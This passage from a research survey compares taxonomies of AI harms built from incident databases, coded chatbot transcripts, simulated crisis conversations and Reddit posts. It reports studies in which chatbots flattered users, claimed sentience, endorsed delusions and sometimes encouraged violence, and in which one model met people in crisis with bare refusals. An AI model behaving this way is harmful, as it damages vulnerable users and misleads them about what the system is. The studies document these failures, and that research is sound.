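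These exclusions affect some kinds of case more than others. The AI Incident Database's *CSETv1 Charts* give incident totals with and without CSET's definition of harm. Applying the definition reduces the number of incidents involving racial discrimination from 43 to 37, and the number in arts, entertainment and recreation from 35 to 19. As a result, entertainment drops from second to third among the sectors, behind transport.

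Other omissions came from choosing which harms to record. Hoffmann and Frase's version for the AI Incident Database tracks three intangible harms: detrimental content, unequal treatment of protected groups, and violations of rights or democratic norms. They knew that psychological harm and loss of privacy also mattered, but chose these three because they appeared fairly often, interested policymakers and were relatively easy to identify from news reports. Psychological harm is therefore missing from the resulting counts regardless of how often it happened.

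### What the MIT tracker added

The MIT AI Incident Tracker's *Harm Taxonomy* adapts ten categories from CSET and adds psychological harm, epistemic harm (broadly, damage to people's ability to know what is true), and child sexual exploitation and abuse. A language model uses reports from the AI Incident Database to rate each incident in all 13 categories, on a five-point scale from negligible to catastrophic. Its ratings agree with the consensus of human experts about as well as two experts working separately agree with each other.

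The three additions don't necessarily show that AI has started to cause new kinds of harm, because at least one of them was already known. Hoffmann and Frase named psychological harm in 2023 and decided not to record it. Epistemic harm overlaps with CSET's category for misinformation and other detrimental content, but focuses on the effect on the people who receive it. The AI Incident Database has made a similar change. Under version 2 of Atherton and McGregor's guide, from October 2026, editors can tag "epistemic integrity" as a harmed interest. Child sexual exploitation differs from the other two because it is an offence, and its victims would usually suffer psychological harm as well.

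The additions are better evidence that a list can miss an important topic even after its builders have read many real cases. CSET's annotators used the same database but had a different idea of what was worth counting and what they could judge reliably.

### Testing categories on cases

AIAAIC's taxonomy had a more elaborate test. Abercrombie and colleagues began work in June 2023 with more than 25 volunteers, who surveyed about 50 users of the repository and reviewed existing taxonomies and human rights charters. They asked outside experts to comment on a draft, then tested it on real incidents.

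Between February and April 2024, the group ran nine rounds of annotation, producing more than 1,000 annotations of 39 incidents. Volunteers chose harms from menus that displayed the definitions. A program calculated Krippendorff's alpha for each incident, and the group discussed the incidents annotators disagreed on and revised the definitions. The group expected average agreement to rise as the taxonomy improved, but never to reach 1.

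The resulting taxonomy divides the nine types of harm into 69 specific harms, some of which overlap. For example, it lists damage to one person's health under physical harm and damage to public health under societal harm.

This process is good at exposing vague definitions. It is less able to show that the categories are the right ones, because a group can agree on a convention that outsiders would find odd. Abercrombie and colleagues acknowledge that nobody outside the working group had tested the taxonomy. Thirty-nine incidents are also too few to test 69 harms thoroughly. Abercrombie and colleagues described the 2024 taxonomy as a first version that would keep changing, so the count of 69 applies to that version, which Li and colleagues used the following year.

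### What 499 generative AI incidents contained

Li and colleagues combined the AI Incident Database with AIAAIC and kept the 499 incidents in which a generative AI system was at fault. They left out the OECD monitor because it is automated and uses a broader definition. They drew their first list of harms from older taxonomies, including AIAAIC's, and revised it as they read the incidents.

Two of the researchers trained together on a random tenth of the incidents. They coded the rest independently and discussed every disagreement until they reached consensus. They assigned each incident up to two types of harm, up to two groups of victims, and as many failure modes as applied. If an incident involved more than two types of harm, they kept the two most severe, judged by how many people the harm could affect and how badly.

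News reports often don't establish whether anyone came to harm, so the coders assumed the worst plausible outcome when this was unclear. In one incident, a chatbot persuaded a user to have their dog put down. Nobody knew whether this was the wrong decision, but the coders assumed that it was and that the owner had suffered significantly. This rule kept poorly documented cases in the study, but the totals therefore include assumed harms as well as confirmed ones.

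The final taxonomy has 41 harms in 12 categories. Because an incident could have two harms, the counts add up to 802.

| Category | Times coded | Most common harm in the category |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | 178 | Impersonation or identity theft (108) |
| Political and economic | 106 | Political manipulation or interference (95) |
| Misinformation | 84 | Spreading misconceptions or false beliefs (68) |
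| Societal and cultural | 80 | Overburdening ecosystems (26) |
| Reputational | 80 | Loss of confidence or trust (58) |
| Representation and toxicity | 71 | Toxic content (48) |
| Psychological | 69 | Sexualization (46) |
| Financial and business | 62 | Loss of money or earnings (52) |
| Privacy and security | 47 | Exclusion; cyberattacks (11 each) |
| Human rights and civil liberties | 14 | Erosion of due process (13) |
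| Physical | 9 | Loss of life (5) |
| Environmental | 2 | Pollution; excessive energy use (1 each) |

The category names can mislead. All but one of the 178 entries under "Autonomy" involve impersonation or the loss of copyright or similar rights, rather than people losing control over their decisions. Li and colleagues took their definition of autonomy from AIAAIC, which includes control over one's identity and creative output.

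The only harm the coders had not found in earlier literature was "overburdening ecosystems", in which AI-generated material swamps a place intended for human work. Several magazines, for example, stopped accepting online submissions because they received so many poor AI-written ones. The coders recorded this harm 26 times, almost three times as often as all physical harms combined. Experts had written for many years about AI devaluing human creativity, but had paid less attention to the immediate burden on editors who have to read the submissions.

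The older lists, written by people anticipating the harms of generative AI, had already named all but one of the 41 harms later found in these news reports. This suggests that the lists cover most of the relevant topics. However, the coders started from those lists, which weakens the evidence, and the result applies only to harms that reach the news.

The two studies differ greatly in emphasis. Of the documents that Slattery and colleagues reviewed, 38% mention environmental harm and 33% mention overreliance and unsafe use. Li and colleagues coded only two environmental harms and one case of overreliance. The first figures are shares of documents and the second are counts of harms, but a reader who used either set to infer the priorities in the other would be badly wrong.

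They also identified 14 failure modes, which they grouped by the stage at which things went wrong:

- **Design (112):** problematic data collection, poor training data and heavy use of resources.
- **Development and evaluation (118):** five modes, of which hallucination, in which a system presents false claims as facts, was the most common (56).
- **Release (9):** the developer did not explain the system's limits or did not anticipate how people would use it.
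- **Use (301):** malicious use (198), undisclosed or unwelcome use (80), improper use (23) and disputes over whether anyone had used AI at all (7).

Some harms required two failures, as when a model invented legal cases and lawyers cited them in court without checking them. Li and colleagues point out that preventing either failure might have prevented the harm. They also caution that news reports cannot establish cause, so their study shows only which failures and harms tend to occur together.

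### Who is harmed

Most of the incidents harmed people who had not chosen to use the system. Those harmed included women whose faces appeared in deepfake pornography, companies deceived by fraudsters, and voters who saw fabricated images. Only reputational harm tended to fall on the people or organisations using or supplying the AI.

An earlier study, *Decoding Real-World Artificial Intelligence Incidents* (Velázquez and colleagues, 2024), found the reverse. It used language models to classify 639 incident reports covering all kinds of AI. According to Li and colleagues, the vast majority of these incidents harmed the person interacting directly with the system, and most were not malicious. Both studies found that autonomy harms were the most common, but this agreement may mean little because Li and colleagues' category is so broad.

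Li and colleagues attribute the difference to the technology, because generative AI makes it easy to imitate people and the victim is usually someone other than the user. They cite *Not My Voice!* (Hutiri, Papakyriakopoulos and Xiang, 2024), which found that most harms from speech generators fell on people who had not interacted with them. Their own data are better evidence, because the same coders applied the same rules to every kind of system. Hallucination was a prevalent failure for systems that produce text, while malicious use was the most common failure for images, video and audio. Hallucination was also the failure most often linked to harm to users and developers. The kind of system therefore seems to affect who is harmed even when the method does not change.

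Method could still explain part of the gap. Li and colleagues count people as interacting with a system only if they do so directly and intentionally. Hoffmann and Frase mention a pedestrian whom a self-driving Uber killed in Arizona in 2018. She had not chosen to use the car, so this definition makes her a third party, but a language model asked who was interacting with the AI might well have included her. The same problem arises with a job applicant whom an algorithm rejects. In incidents with more than two harms, the rule of keeping the two most severe also favours harms that affect large groups, which would push the results towards third parties.

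The technology convincingly explains the difference in malicious use, since deepfakes are so prominent among the 499 incidents. Whether it also explains the difference in who was harmed is less certain, because so much depends on how interaction is defined. Having the same coders classify generative and older AI systems under one set of rules would separate the two explanations, but Li and colleagues coded only generative systems.

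Neither result shows that generative AI is safe for its users. Li and colleagues note that dependence, isolation and declining critical thinking may mainly affect users, and that incident databases are unlikely to record these harms.

### Harms without a date

Suppose a translator loses a few commissions every month as clients switch to AI, and after two years she gives up the profession. Her loss is serious, but nothing happened on any particular day that a newspaper would report, and no editor could say which system was responsible.

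The definition of an incident accounts for part of this gap. Li and colleagues note that both of their databases define an incident as a single event, which AIAAIC also requires to be sudden. They also chose not to guess at long-term effects. If a model copied an artist's work, they coded the copyright violation but not the possible decline of the profession. Their dataset contains one instance of job loss. The MIT AI Incident Tracker also rates one incident at a time, so it does not capture labour displacement.

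Editors make some exceptions. Paeth and colleagues discuss the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities wrongly accused thousands of families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. It is unclear when the algorithm entered the process or when the harm ended. The editors recorded the scandal as one incident, though they could have recorded it as thousands. The database also has an entry for YouTube's recommendations, which reportedly showed more election-fraud videos to people who already doubted the result, although it is hard to identify any individual this harmed. Paeth and colleagues call such cases perhaps the hardest to analyse and compare. Under Atherton and McGregor's current guide, a bounded campaign can count as an incident, but a study that reports only a general pattern counts as an issue.

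A broader definition would not solve the problem alone. The OECD's definition already includes a "circumstance or series of events", which could cover a gradual decline in translators' work, but its monitor still depends on journalists to report the decline, and they need an occasion to do so, such as a strike, a lawsuit or an open letter. Li and colleagues suspect that the press overreports sensational and familiar harms such as deepfakes, and that people hide their use of AI at work or university. Language narrows the selection further. In March 2023, more than 99% of the reports in the AI Incident Database were English-language articles, according to Hoffmann and Frase.

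Ledford (2025), in *Does artificial intelligence harm labour?*, examined how these limits affect what policymakers can learn about work. In the OECD monitor, Ledford found 600 US incidents from January 2023 to August 2024 that listed workers among those affected. The monitor classed 35% of them as future threats, compared with 25% of its incidents overall. The share was 70% in arts, entertainment and recreation, where Hollywood strikes had attracted heavy coverage. Ledford warns that reliance on news probably makes some industries look more exposed than they are.

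The AI Incident Database had no filter for workers, so Ledford searched its 721 incidents for terms such as "hiring", "firing" and "workplace", read the results and judged that 57 concerned AI's effects on labour. The search terms were unreliable. All six incidents that matched "scheduling" were relevant, but only 11 of the 33 that matched "compensation" were. News reports also described the same event differently. Some stories about Amazon's recruiting tool, which discriminated against women, blamed the data, while others presented the tool as better than human judgement. The articles collected for an incident could therefore affect whether it appeared to be about labour.

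Ledford concludes that neither tracker is an adequate basis for labour policy. The study shows that labour harms are hard to find and that press coverage gives a distorted view of them. It cannot show how many are missing, because Ledford searched only incidents already in the trackers. In the set drawn from the AI Incident Database, Ledford also left out speculated harms that had not yet happened. Ledford suggests studying risks to workers with methods from fields such as epidemiology. An epidemiologist could compare earnings or injuries in workplaces that had adopted AI with those in similar workplaces that had not, without relying on news reports of individual events.

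## Taxonomies built by coding chat transcripts

Growing dependence on a chatbot rarely makes the news, but chat transcripts record it. Researchers who obtain transcripts can label what the user and the chatbot do, then group the labels into categories. Social scientists have long used this method, called qualitative coding, on interviews. Coders get closer to events than incident researchers do because they read the conversation itself.

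### From conversation to codebook

Chatbot companies hold nearly all chat transcripts, so outside researchers usually rely on people who donate their own. Researchers also have to decide which transcripts to leave out, such as those in which the user is only writing fiction.

Next they choose the unit to code, which may be a single message (often called a turn), a whole conversation, or everything one person has written. In an invented example, a man tells a chatbot that his sister has stopped answering his calls, and it replies that this must hurt. He asks whether to drive to her house. It tells him to trust his instincts and adds that it will always be there for him. He writes that nobody else listens to him like this, and it thanks him for his trust. He then decides to cancel dinner with friends to keep talking to the chatbot, and it replies that it would love that.

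A coder who labels each message would record the man's distress, request for advice, isolation and change of plans, and the chatbot's sympathy, reassurance, thanks and affection. Only the chatbot's last reply would look worrying, so this coder would report that a quarter of its messages were worrying. A coder who labels the whole conversation might give it a single code, "encourages withdrawal from other people", and report that the conversation was worrying. Neither coder would know whether the man kept seeing his friends.

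Most teams start with categories from an older list and also use open coding, writing labels as they read and merging them later. They refine the codebook over several batches of messages until new batches stop changing it much.

Nobody can read hundreds of thousands of messages this closely, so researchers often give the finished codebook to a language model and check a sample of its labels by hand. In the two largest studies of real conversations described below, researchers gave the model each message with only the three or four before it. The model could not detect a pattern that took weeks to develop, although researchers could look for one in the labels afterwards.

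### Delusional spirals

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) studied the chat logs of 19 people who had suffered psychological harm while using chatbots. One came to believe they had invented a way to see into the future and decided to notify space agencies. Another began planning a wedding with a character the chatbot was playing. One died by suicide while messaging the chatbot.

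Users or their relatives supplied the logs. Some responded to a survey that ran from September 2025 to January 2026, others came through the Human Line Project, a non-profit for people who have suffered emotional harm from AI, and journalists referred a few. The logs contain 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations. Where the model is known, it is mostly OpenAI's GPT-4o. The team excluded logs without apparent evidence of delusions, so the sample cannot show how often chatbot users become deluded.

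Five researchers noted themes in samples of the logs and in three complete logs, and borrowed ideas from psychiatric rating scales and diagnostic criteria. They reduced an initial 53 codes to 28, based partly on how worrying each behaviour was and partly on how common it was in these logs. The table shows the share of chatbot or user messages given each code, averaged across participants.

| Group | Chatbot messages | User messages |
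|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Praise or reassurance 65.0%; claims of grand significance 37.5%; restating the user's points 36.3%; claims that others admire the user 3.6%; dismissing counterevidence 2.7% | None |
| Relationship | Friendship 10.8%; romantic interest 9.1%; claims of a unique connection 7.7% | Friendship 21.6%; romantic interest 5.8% |
| Delusional content | Metaphysical themes 41.7%; misstating its abilities 36.7%; endorsing a delusion 29.4%; claiming sentience 21.2% | Treating the chatbot as sentient 20.6%; metaphysical themes 19.3%; treating it as a person 18.7%; expressing a delusion 15.5% |
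| Mental health | None | Isolation 1.6%; reporting a diagnosis 1.4% |
| Self-harm and violence | Discouraging either, facilitating either, or acknowledging the feelings behind either (six codes, each under 0.5%) | Suicidal thoughts and violent thoughts (each about 0.1% or less) |

Averaging across participants matters because one participant supplied 31% of all the messages. If chatbots sent about half the messages, romantic interest appeared in nearly a quarter of theirs, but the average across participants was 9.1%. A few very long romances account for the difference.

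Moore and colleagues report in one passage that more than 70% of chatbot messages showed some form of sycophancy, and in another that more than 80% did. Both figures depend on a broad definition. The code for praise includes emotional reassurance without any praise, so a chatbot that tells a grieving user "that sounds very hard" counts as sycophantic. The study also had no comparison group of people whose conversations had gone well. Moore and colleagues say that many of these behaviours also occur in ordinary conversations, and that their codes describe what happened to these users but cannot identify a delusional conversation.

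Coding each message revealed patterns that a summary of each log would have missed. Moore and colleagues estimate that after a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times more likely to do the same within the next three messages and 3.9 times more likely to claim or imply that it was sentient. After a romantic message from either side, the rest of the conversation also tended to last more than twice as long. They leave open whether romance kept people talking or people who talked for longer became romantic.

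Google's Gemini 3 Flash labelled all the messages. To check its labels, the researchers took 20 messages for each code, ten that the model had flagged and ten at random, and had three people label each one. Overall, the model agreed with the human majority almost as well as the humans agreed with one another, but agreement varied greatly by code. The human majority accepted 13 of the 14 messages that the model had flagged as claims of sentience, but only four of the 13 it had flagged as claims of grand significance, so the table's 37.5% for that code is probably much too high.

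The most alarming result has the same weakness. Moore and colleagues report that after users expressed violent thoughts, the chatbot encouraged violence in a third of cases and discouraged it in 16.7%. (One passage gives 17% for encouragement, which may be a slip for the other figure.) Two researchers read every user message that the model had flagged for suicidal or violent thoughts, and confirmed 69 of the 81 suicidal messages and 82 of the 133 violent ones. But they did not check all the chatbot's replies. In the sample they did check, humans accepted only three of the ten replies that the model had flagged as facilitating violence. The model may have made fewer mistakes in replies to openly violent messages, but the estimate of a third is still uncertain. Also, only two of the 19 participants sent five or more of the violent messages.

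### Two taxonomies from one set of donated chats

Two later studies used conversations that users of the companion apps Replika and Character.AI had donated to the same earlier project. One team studied how chatbots respond to vulnerable people, and the other studied how people come to rely on chatbots and how that reliance affects them.

Chu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *When Chatbots Accommodate*, introduced the AI Companion Vulnerability-Response Taxonomy, which pairs each user turn with the chatbot turn that follows:

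- **The user** expresses distress with an outside cause, expresses distress without one, seeks help, states a significant belief, or does none of these.
- **The chatbot** sets a boundary, pushes back or refers the user elsewhere (one category); offers care and closeness; gives practical support; asks a question; validates feelings; agrees with a belief; or does something else.

The team drafted the codebook from clinical and dialogue research, then revised it over ten rounds, each using 100 turns. The full sample of about 47,000 turns combined 145 donated transcripts with 386 from a four-week study in which 110 people talked weekly to OpenAI's GPT-4.1. Two-thirds of the user turns labelled by Gemini contained no vulnerability.

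Chu and colleagues used the paired turns to estimate how likely each chatbot was to give each type of response to each type of message. When users expressed distress without an outside cause, GPT-4.1 was more likely than the companion apps to give practical support, while Replika mostly asked questions. Over the four weeks, GPT-4.1 asked distressed users fewer questions. Its use of boundaries, pushback and referrals, which were coded as one category, rose when the distress had no outside cause.

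That last result could easily mislead, because the category covers both challenging people and sending them away. When the team divided it up, boundary-setting accounted for 55% of the increase, referral for 37% and real pushback for only 8%. Chu and colleagues had found during development that coders agreed less when categories were finer, but broad categories can hide the most important distinction.

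In a check on 300 exchanges, Gemini agreed with the two human coders about as well as they agreed with each other. However, it found only about a third of the chatbot turns that the humans had put in the combined category, so Chu and colleagues treat their figures for that category as minimums. None of the 12 categories is a harm, and Chu and colleagues do not judge whether any individual response was appropriate.

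Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Reliance to Overreliance*, tried to include harm in their codebook while keeping it separate from behaviour. Their Taxonomy of Relational Risks lists 14 behaviours that may indicate overreliance and, separately, 35 relational harms, which may affect the individual, a particular relationship or the person's wider social life. They drew both lists from published research, including work on friendships, romances and therapy between humans, using 44 papers for the behaviours and 69 for the harms.

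A bad outcome counts as a relational harm only if it has a meaningful link to the AI. If a user tells the chatbot about a miserable day at work, the misery doesn't count. One case that did count was a man who told Replika that his wife had cheated on him, and it responded by asking his name. He replied that he was heartbroken and felt Replika wasn't listening.

Five coders applied the lists to 114 transcripts from 110 adults. Three to five of them read each transcript, and a label survived only if most of them accepted it. Agreement before discussion was reasonably good, with a median alpha of 0.76 for the codes where they could calculate it. At least one reliance behaviour appeared in 72 transcripts (63.2%), and at least one harm in 12 (10.5%). The most widespread were:

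| Reliance behaviour | Transcripts | Relational harm | Transcripts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treating the AI as a genuine companion | 58 | Negative emotions | 8 |
| Sharing details of private life | 35 | Distress | 6 |
| Trusting the AI's personal advice | 22 | Dependency | 6 |
| Depending on it emotionally | 16 | Attachment | 5 |
| Deferring to it on emotional questions | 13 | Sadness | 5 |

Most of the people who showed signs of reliance therefore showed no sign of harm, which a single list combining behaviours and harms would have hidden. Nguyen and colleagues do not fully separate the two lists, though. They class emotional dependence as a behaviour and dependency as a harm, so it is close to true by definition that dependency was the harm that most often accompanied emotional dependence. They also list attachment as a harm, although they accept that attachment to an AI can be meaningful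 without undermining well-being.

Nguyen and colleagues would probably classify some messages quite differently from Chu and colleagues. For example, one man asked a chatbot whether he should keep trying to contact a girl he liked. Nguyen and colleagues treat this as dependency that accompanies deference to the AI, but it looks like ordinary help-seeking under Chu and colleagues' definitions. Chu and colleagues also code reassurance as emotional validation, a form of support, while Moore and colleagues count it as sycophancy. The codebooks cover many of the same topics, but counts from one can't be converted into counts from another.

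The studies also treat fiction differently. Both teams that used the donated chats removed transcripts that were only storytelling, since a character's despair is weak evidence of the user's. Moore and colleagues kept romantic roleplay between user and chatbot. One of their participants started out writing fiction and came to believe that the chatbot was a sentient version of one of the characters. A filter for fiction could remove the early part of such a case.

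### Categories drawn by an algorithm

In all three studies, people set the boundaries between categories. *Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions* (Archiwaranguprok, Albrecht and colleagues, 2025) used an algorithm to set them, and analyzed simulated conversations instead of real ones.

The study started with 18 reported cases in which a chatbot had contributed to severe psychological harm, three for each of six conditions: addiction, anorexia, depression, homicide, psychosis and suicide. GPT-5 turned the cases into 2,160 scenarios with users of different ages, genders and incomes. It wrote all the users' messages in advance, following clinical models of how each condition gets worse. Four language models replied to these messages. GPT-5-mini, a smaller model, judged that 51,693 of the replies (about 37% of those it assessed) made the user's situation worse.

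The researchers converted each harmful reply, together with the user's message, into an embedding, a long list of numbers that represents the meaning of the text. They grouped the embeddings with k-means, which divides items into a chosen number of groups so that each item is close to its group's average. They tried between two and 15 groups, kept the number that separated the groups most cleanly, and repeated the process inside each group. GPT-5-mini read 10 to 15 examples from every subgroup and named it.

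| Group | Share of harmful replies | Subgroups | Conditions it mostly came from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional minimization | 35.1% | 2 | Psychosis (38.4%), suicide (20.6%), depression (17.0%) |
| Maladaptive support patterns | 29.8% | 9 | Addiction (55.0%) |
| Aggression escalation | 22.5% | 2 | Homicide (87.1%) |
| Eating disorder enablement | 12.6% | 2 | Anorexia (94.3%) |

Two of the four groups largely reproduce conditions that the researchers built into the simulation. Because each embedding included the user's message, the algorithm could group replies by what the user was talking about as well as by how the chatbot failed. A harmful reply about food would tend to be placed near other replies about food, even if it was harmful for the same reason as a reply about revenge.

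The names are also a problem, because GPT-5-mini called three of the 15 subgroups "Minimizing Emotional Distress". The largest of the three mostly concerns suicide and depression, another consists mainly of replies that treat psychotic experiences as interesting coincidences, and the third mostly contains GPT-5 replies that normalize distress, often in addiction scenarios. Human coders would probably have noticed the repetition and merged or renamed the subgroups.

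The algorithm separated out one failure that people might have overlooked, a subgroup of 810 replies consisting mostly of the bare refusal "I can't help with that". One model, Llama 4 Maverick, produced 98.4% of these replies. Someone checking only for dangerous advice would have passed them as safe, but Archiwaranguprok and colleagues argue that the refusals abandon a person in crisis without offering any other source of help.

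Before the algorithm ran, the researchers still had to use their own judgement to choose the cases, decide what to embed and tell GPT-5-mini what counts as harmful. GPT-5-mini assessed each reply without seeing the earlier conversation. It was given a description of the scenario that included the expected bad outcome, which no coder of real chats would have had. The users' messages were also fixed, so a simulated user deteriorated however good the replies were. The simulation can therefore show how models respond to people at different stages of a crisis, but not whether the replies make the crisis worse.

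### Who and what a transcript leaves out

Coding transcripts mainly produces categories of behaviour. All of Moore and colleagues' and Chu and colleagues' codes describe something a user or chatbot says or does, as do Nguyen and colleagues' 14 signs of reliance. The main exception is Nguyen and colleagues' list of 35 harms. Thirteen of these never appeared in the transcripts, and those that did were mostly emotions that users had put into words. A transcript can show someone becoming angry with a chatbot, but job loss or an injury appears only if the user mentions it.

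The harms in these studies also fall mostly on the person in the chat. In the incidents that Li and colleagues coded from news reports, by contrast, most victims had not chosen to use the system. Other people appear in the transcripts, as targets of violent thoughts or partners in troubled relationships, but only through what the user says about them. The focus on users partly reflects the researchers' interests, since all four teams set out to study companionship or psychological harm. A team looking for misuse could find users asking for help with fraud, but the transcripts would still not show the victims.

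The emphasis differs just as much. Li and colleagues recorded overreliance only once, while Nguyen and colleagues found possible signs of it in most of their transcripts. The two figures aren't quite comparable, because Nguyen and colleagues don't treat reliance as a harm in itself and their participants had all chosen to use companion apps.

All the real conversations came from volunteers, which probably biases the samples in different directions. Moore and colleagues specifically recruited people whom chatbots had harmed. The donated companion chats came from 167 of 303 surveyed users, and people may well have held back the most painful or embarrassing conversations. A few heavy users also dominate the counts. Five transcripts contain 61% of the turns that Nguyen and colleagues coded for reliance.

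The researchers acknowledge these problems. Moore and colleagues do not claim their sample is representative, and they ask companies to share anonymized records of harmful and borderline cases with independent researchers. Chu and colleagues added the four-week study, in which they controlled which chatbot people used, and they treat most of their comparisons between user groups as exploratory. Nguyen and colleagues warn that their percentages measure how visible a behaviour is in their data, not how common it is in users' lives.

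Even a larger and more representative sample of transcripts would not show whether a message caused harm. Moore and colleagues have the best evidence that serious harm occurred, because journalists had corroborated the real-life events in some of the logs. But they do not have diagnoses or health outcomes for most participants, and they say that researchers need long-term studies to establish whether particular messages cause harm. Chu and colleagues used questionnaire scores for depression, anxiety and loneliness to compare how chatbots treated different users, but did not use them to test whether the conversations changed anyone's health.

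Nguyen and colleagues' rule about a meaningful link partly addresses this problem by letting coders reject distress that plainly has another source, but coders still have to infer the link from the text. For example, one user said that talking to the chatbot had made them realize how lonely they were. The coders counted this as a negative emotion arising from the relationship, although the user was already lonely and noticing it might have helped them.

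Nguyen and colleagues accept that their design cannot establish cause. They propose following people over time and combining their chats with usage records and their own accounts of life offline. Surveys of delusion and other harms already collect such accounts. The need for this fuller data is clearest for habits that develop slowly. Compulsively returning to the chatbot appeared only once in the 114 transcripts, but the median chat history covered only about two and a half hours among donors whose files had usable timestamps.

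## Taxonomies built from user reports

Transcripts don't show what happens to users after a chat ends, so researchers have to rely on what people report in forum posts, complaint forms and surveys. These reports can cover hospital stays, job losses and divorces, but they can be mistaken or incomplete, and researchers can rarely check them.

### Posts, forms and surveys

People who post on a forum unprompted choose what to write about, how to word it and when to post. People who fill in a form for reporting AI harm have already decided that AI harmed them or someone they know, and the form's wording suggests which harms to report. Surveys reach people who would never have posted or complained, but the researchers choose the subject, and many answers are guesses about what might happen.

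Even unprompted accounts depend on where people write them. Hossain, Jahan and Shammo (2026), in *What Users Think of Generative AI*, analysed 17,012 app store reviews of six AI apps, including ChatGPT and Claude. The topics with the highest share of negative reviews were advertising (91%), signing in (89%), unreliable servers (83%) and subscription prices (73%). App store reviews are meant for rating a product, so people mostly write about the product. The software that grouped the reviews also handled abstract subjects such as trust and privacy poorly, so the results may understate how often people raised them.

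The wording of a reporting form can influence who fills it in. Digital Rights Watch's *AI Harms Register* (2026), a form from an Australian campaign group, opens with examples of chatbot-assisted suicides, "nudify" apps and the use of people's culture as data. Someone whose insurer used an algorithm to reject a claim might wonder whether the form was meant for them. SPIRALS, a research project at Stanford University, instead asks whether people have had a harmful experience with a chatbot, and lets them attach transcripts. That question doesn't specify a type of harm, but it covers only chatbots, so the victim of a deepfake would have no reason to reply.

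User reports can also come from forms sent to people who have posted about their experiences online. Michigan Public's *AI chatbots upended their lives. Now they're finding support from each other* (2026) describes how Etienne Brisson, a Canadian business coach, began looking for help after a relative became convinced that ChatGPT was sentient and spent three weeks in hospital. Brisson searched Reddit for similar stories and asked the people who posted them to fill in a form. In the first week he messaged about 25 people and received about ten replies, which described six deaths or hospitalisations. The effort grew into the Human Line Project, which helped Moore and colleagues find chat logs.

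### What people post on Reddit

Rowe, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Move Fast and Mend Things*, built a taxonomy from Reddit posts on a much larger scale. The team, most of whom worked at Google, collected 5.7 million posts from 1,000 subreddits, dated between January 2025 and June 2026. Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite picked out 575,000 posts that described a harm or worry connected with AI. The researchers told it to reject general complaints about account access, hypothetical harms (unless the author was clearly distressed), and posts that did not mention an AI tool.

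They set the filter to keep doubtful posts rather than risk missing relevant ones. When two researchers checked 100 of its decisions, they judged 35 of the 50 posts it had kept to be relevant and found one relevant post among the 50 it had rejected. The filter rejected about nine posts for every one it kept. If that one-in-50 rate held for all the rejected posts, the filter missed about 100,000 relevant ones, though a single case is a weak basis for an estimate.

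The team did not give the model an older taxonomy to start from, although it may have known some from its training. It built the categories in four steps:

1. The model wrote a summary of each post and extracted short concepts from it, such as "API token leaks", producing 1.6 million concepts.
2. It merged similar concepts in batches of 200, then repeated the process, which left about 43,000.
3. The researchers ranked these by the number of posts behind them and gave the top 20,000 to the model in a single prompt. They asked for a two-level hierarchy with between two and eight subcategories in each category.
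4. The model read each full post again and assigned every category that clearly applied.

The resulting taxonomy has 12 categories and 47 subcategories. A post could belong to several categories, so the shares below add up to more than 100%.

| Category | Share of posts | Largest subcategory (posts) |
|---|---|---|
| User frustration | 45% | Minor annoyances (99,458) |
| Hallucinations and inaccuracies | 16% | Failure to follow instructions (32,427) |
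| Psychological distress | 14% | Anxiety about AI (40,959) |
| Technical glitches and outages | 14% | Bugs and crashes (37,746) |
| Platform moderation and lack of redress | 14% | Blocking of harmless content (24,513) |
| Privacy violations | 13% | Exposure of personal information (36,045) |
| Bias and unfairness | 12% | Treatment of gig workers (34,023) |
| Financial harm | 11% | Job displacement (24,336) |
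| Autonomous agents and devices | 9% | Faulty smart devices and robots (23,241) |
| Misleading content | 8% | Deepfakes (14,929) |
| Cybersecurity | 2% | Attacks through malicious prompts (3,493) |
| Intellectual property | 2% | Copying of artistic style (5,847) |

Posts capture some of the gradual harms that news reports miss. Li and colleagues recorded job loss and overreliance only once each in their 499 news incidents, but 24,336 Reddit posts concerned job displacement and 19,100 concerned addiction to AI or dependence on it. Some of these posts may express fear of losing work rather than an actual loss, but a translator who is gradually losing commissions can describe it in a post without waiting for a journalist to report it.

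The subcategories also separate problems that need different remedies. Under privacy, one person was terrified that intimate conversations with a chatbot would leak, even though they had been deleted. Another saw a junior colleague paste more than 200 customer records into a chatbot. Others complained that updates kept undoing their opt-outs from AI training on their data. A company could respond with clearer deletion rules, controls on staff use and permanent opt-outs.

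The boundaries are less reliable. Eleven of the 12 categories have exactly four subcategories and the other has three, although the model could have used two to eight. The harms people post about are unlikely to divide so evenly, so the pattern probably comes from the model. Rowe and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell how human researchers would have divided the same posts, and people checking the model's labels often disagreed about which ones were right.

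### Comparing the Reddit categories with the MIT list

Two of the researchers used category names and descriptions to check whether the Reddit taxonomy covered each of the 24 subdomains in the MIT AI Risk Repository. They judged that it fully covered 13, partly covered eight, and did not cover three: power centralization, environmental harm, and AI welfare and rights.

The 13 full matches include unfair discrimination, loss of privacy, false information, fraud, overreliance, and inequality and job quality. The two lists therefore agree substantially on topics, although one began with published research and the other with ordinary people's posts. The partial matches are looser. Reddit's cybersecurity categories cover cyberattacks but not weapons. The researchers matched "competitive dynamics", meaning rivalry between AI developers, with complaints about exaggerated marketing. They also matched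 AI pursuing its own goals with chatbots that ignore instructions and agents that act without permission. Someone worried about AI deliberately resisting human control might not accept a chatbot's failure to follow instructions as even partial coverage.

Rowe and colleagues found some Reddit posts on the missing topics, but too few for a category. Their method made this likely, because they ranked concepts by number of posts and discarded more than half before building the hierarchy. Even the smallest surviving subcategory, plagiarism, has 1,324 posts. If they had followed the rule suggested by Nickerson and colleagues, that a category needs at least one object, a few posts about power centralization could have been enough.

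In the other direction, Rowe and colleagues name four harms that they say the MIT taxonomy lacks:

- unfair treatment of gig workers by the algorithms that manage them
- the use of customers' data to train AI without proper consent
- the extra work that falls on staff when managers adopt AI too early
- grief when a company changes or withdraws an AI companion

The first two look more like finer divisions of existing topics. The researchers matched the treatment of gig workers to MIT's subdomain on inequality and job quality, and training without consent to its subdomain on the devaluation of human effort. Grief over an AI companion is a stronger candidate for a missing topic, since they found no direct equivalent in any expert taxonomy they reviewed. They assigned 8,477 posts to this topic, about 1.5% of the total. One person described months of companionship with a model and wrote that they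 still cried from grief.

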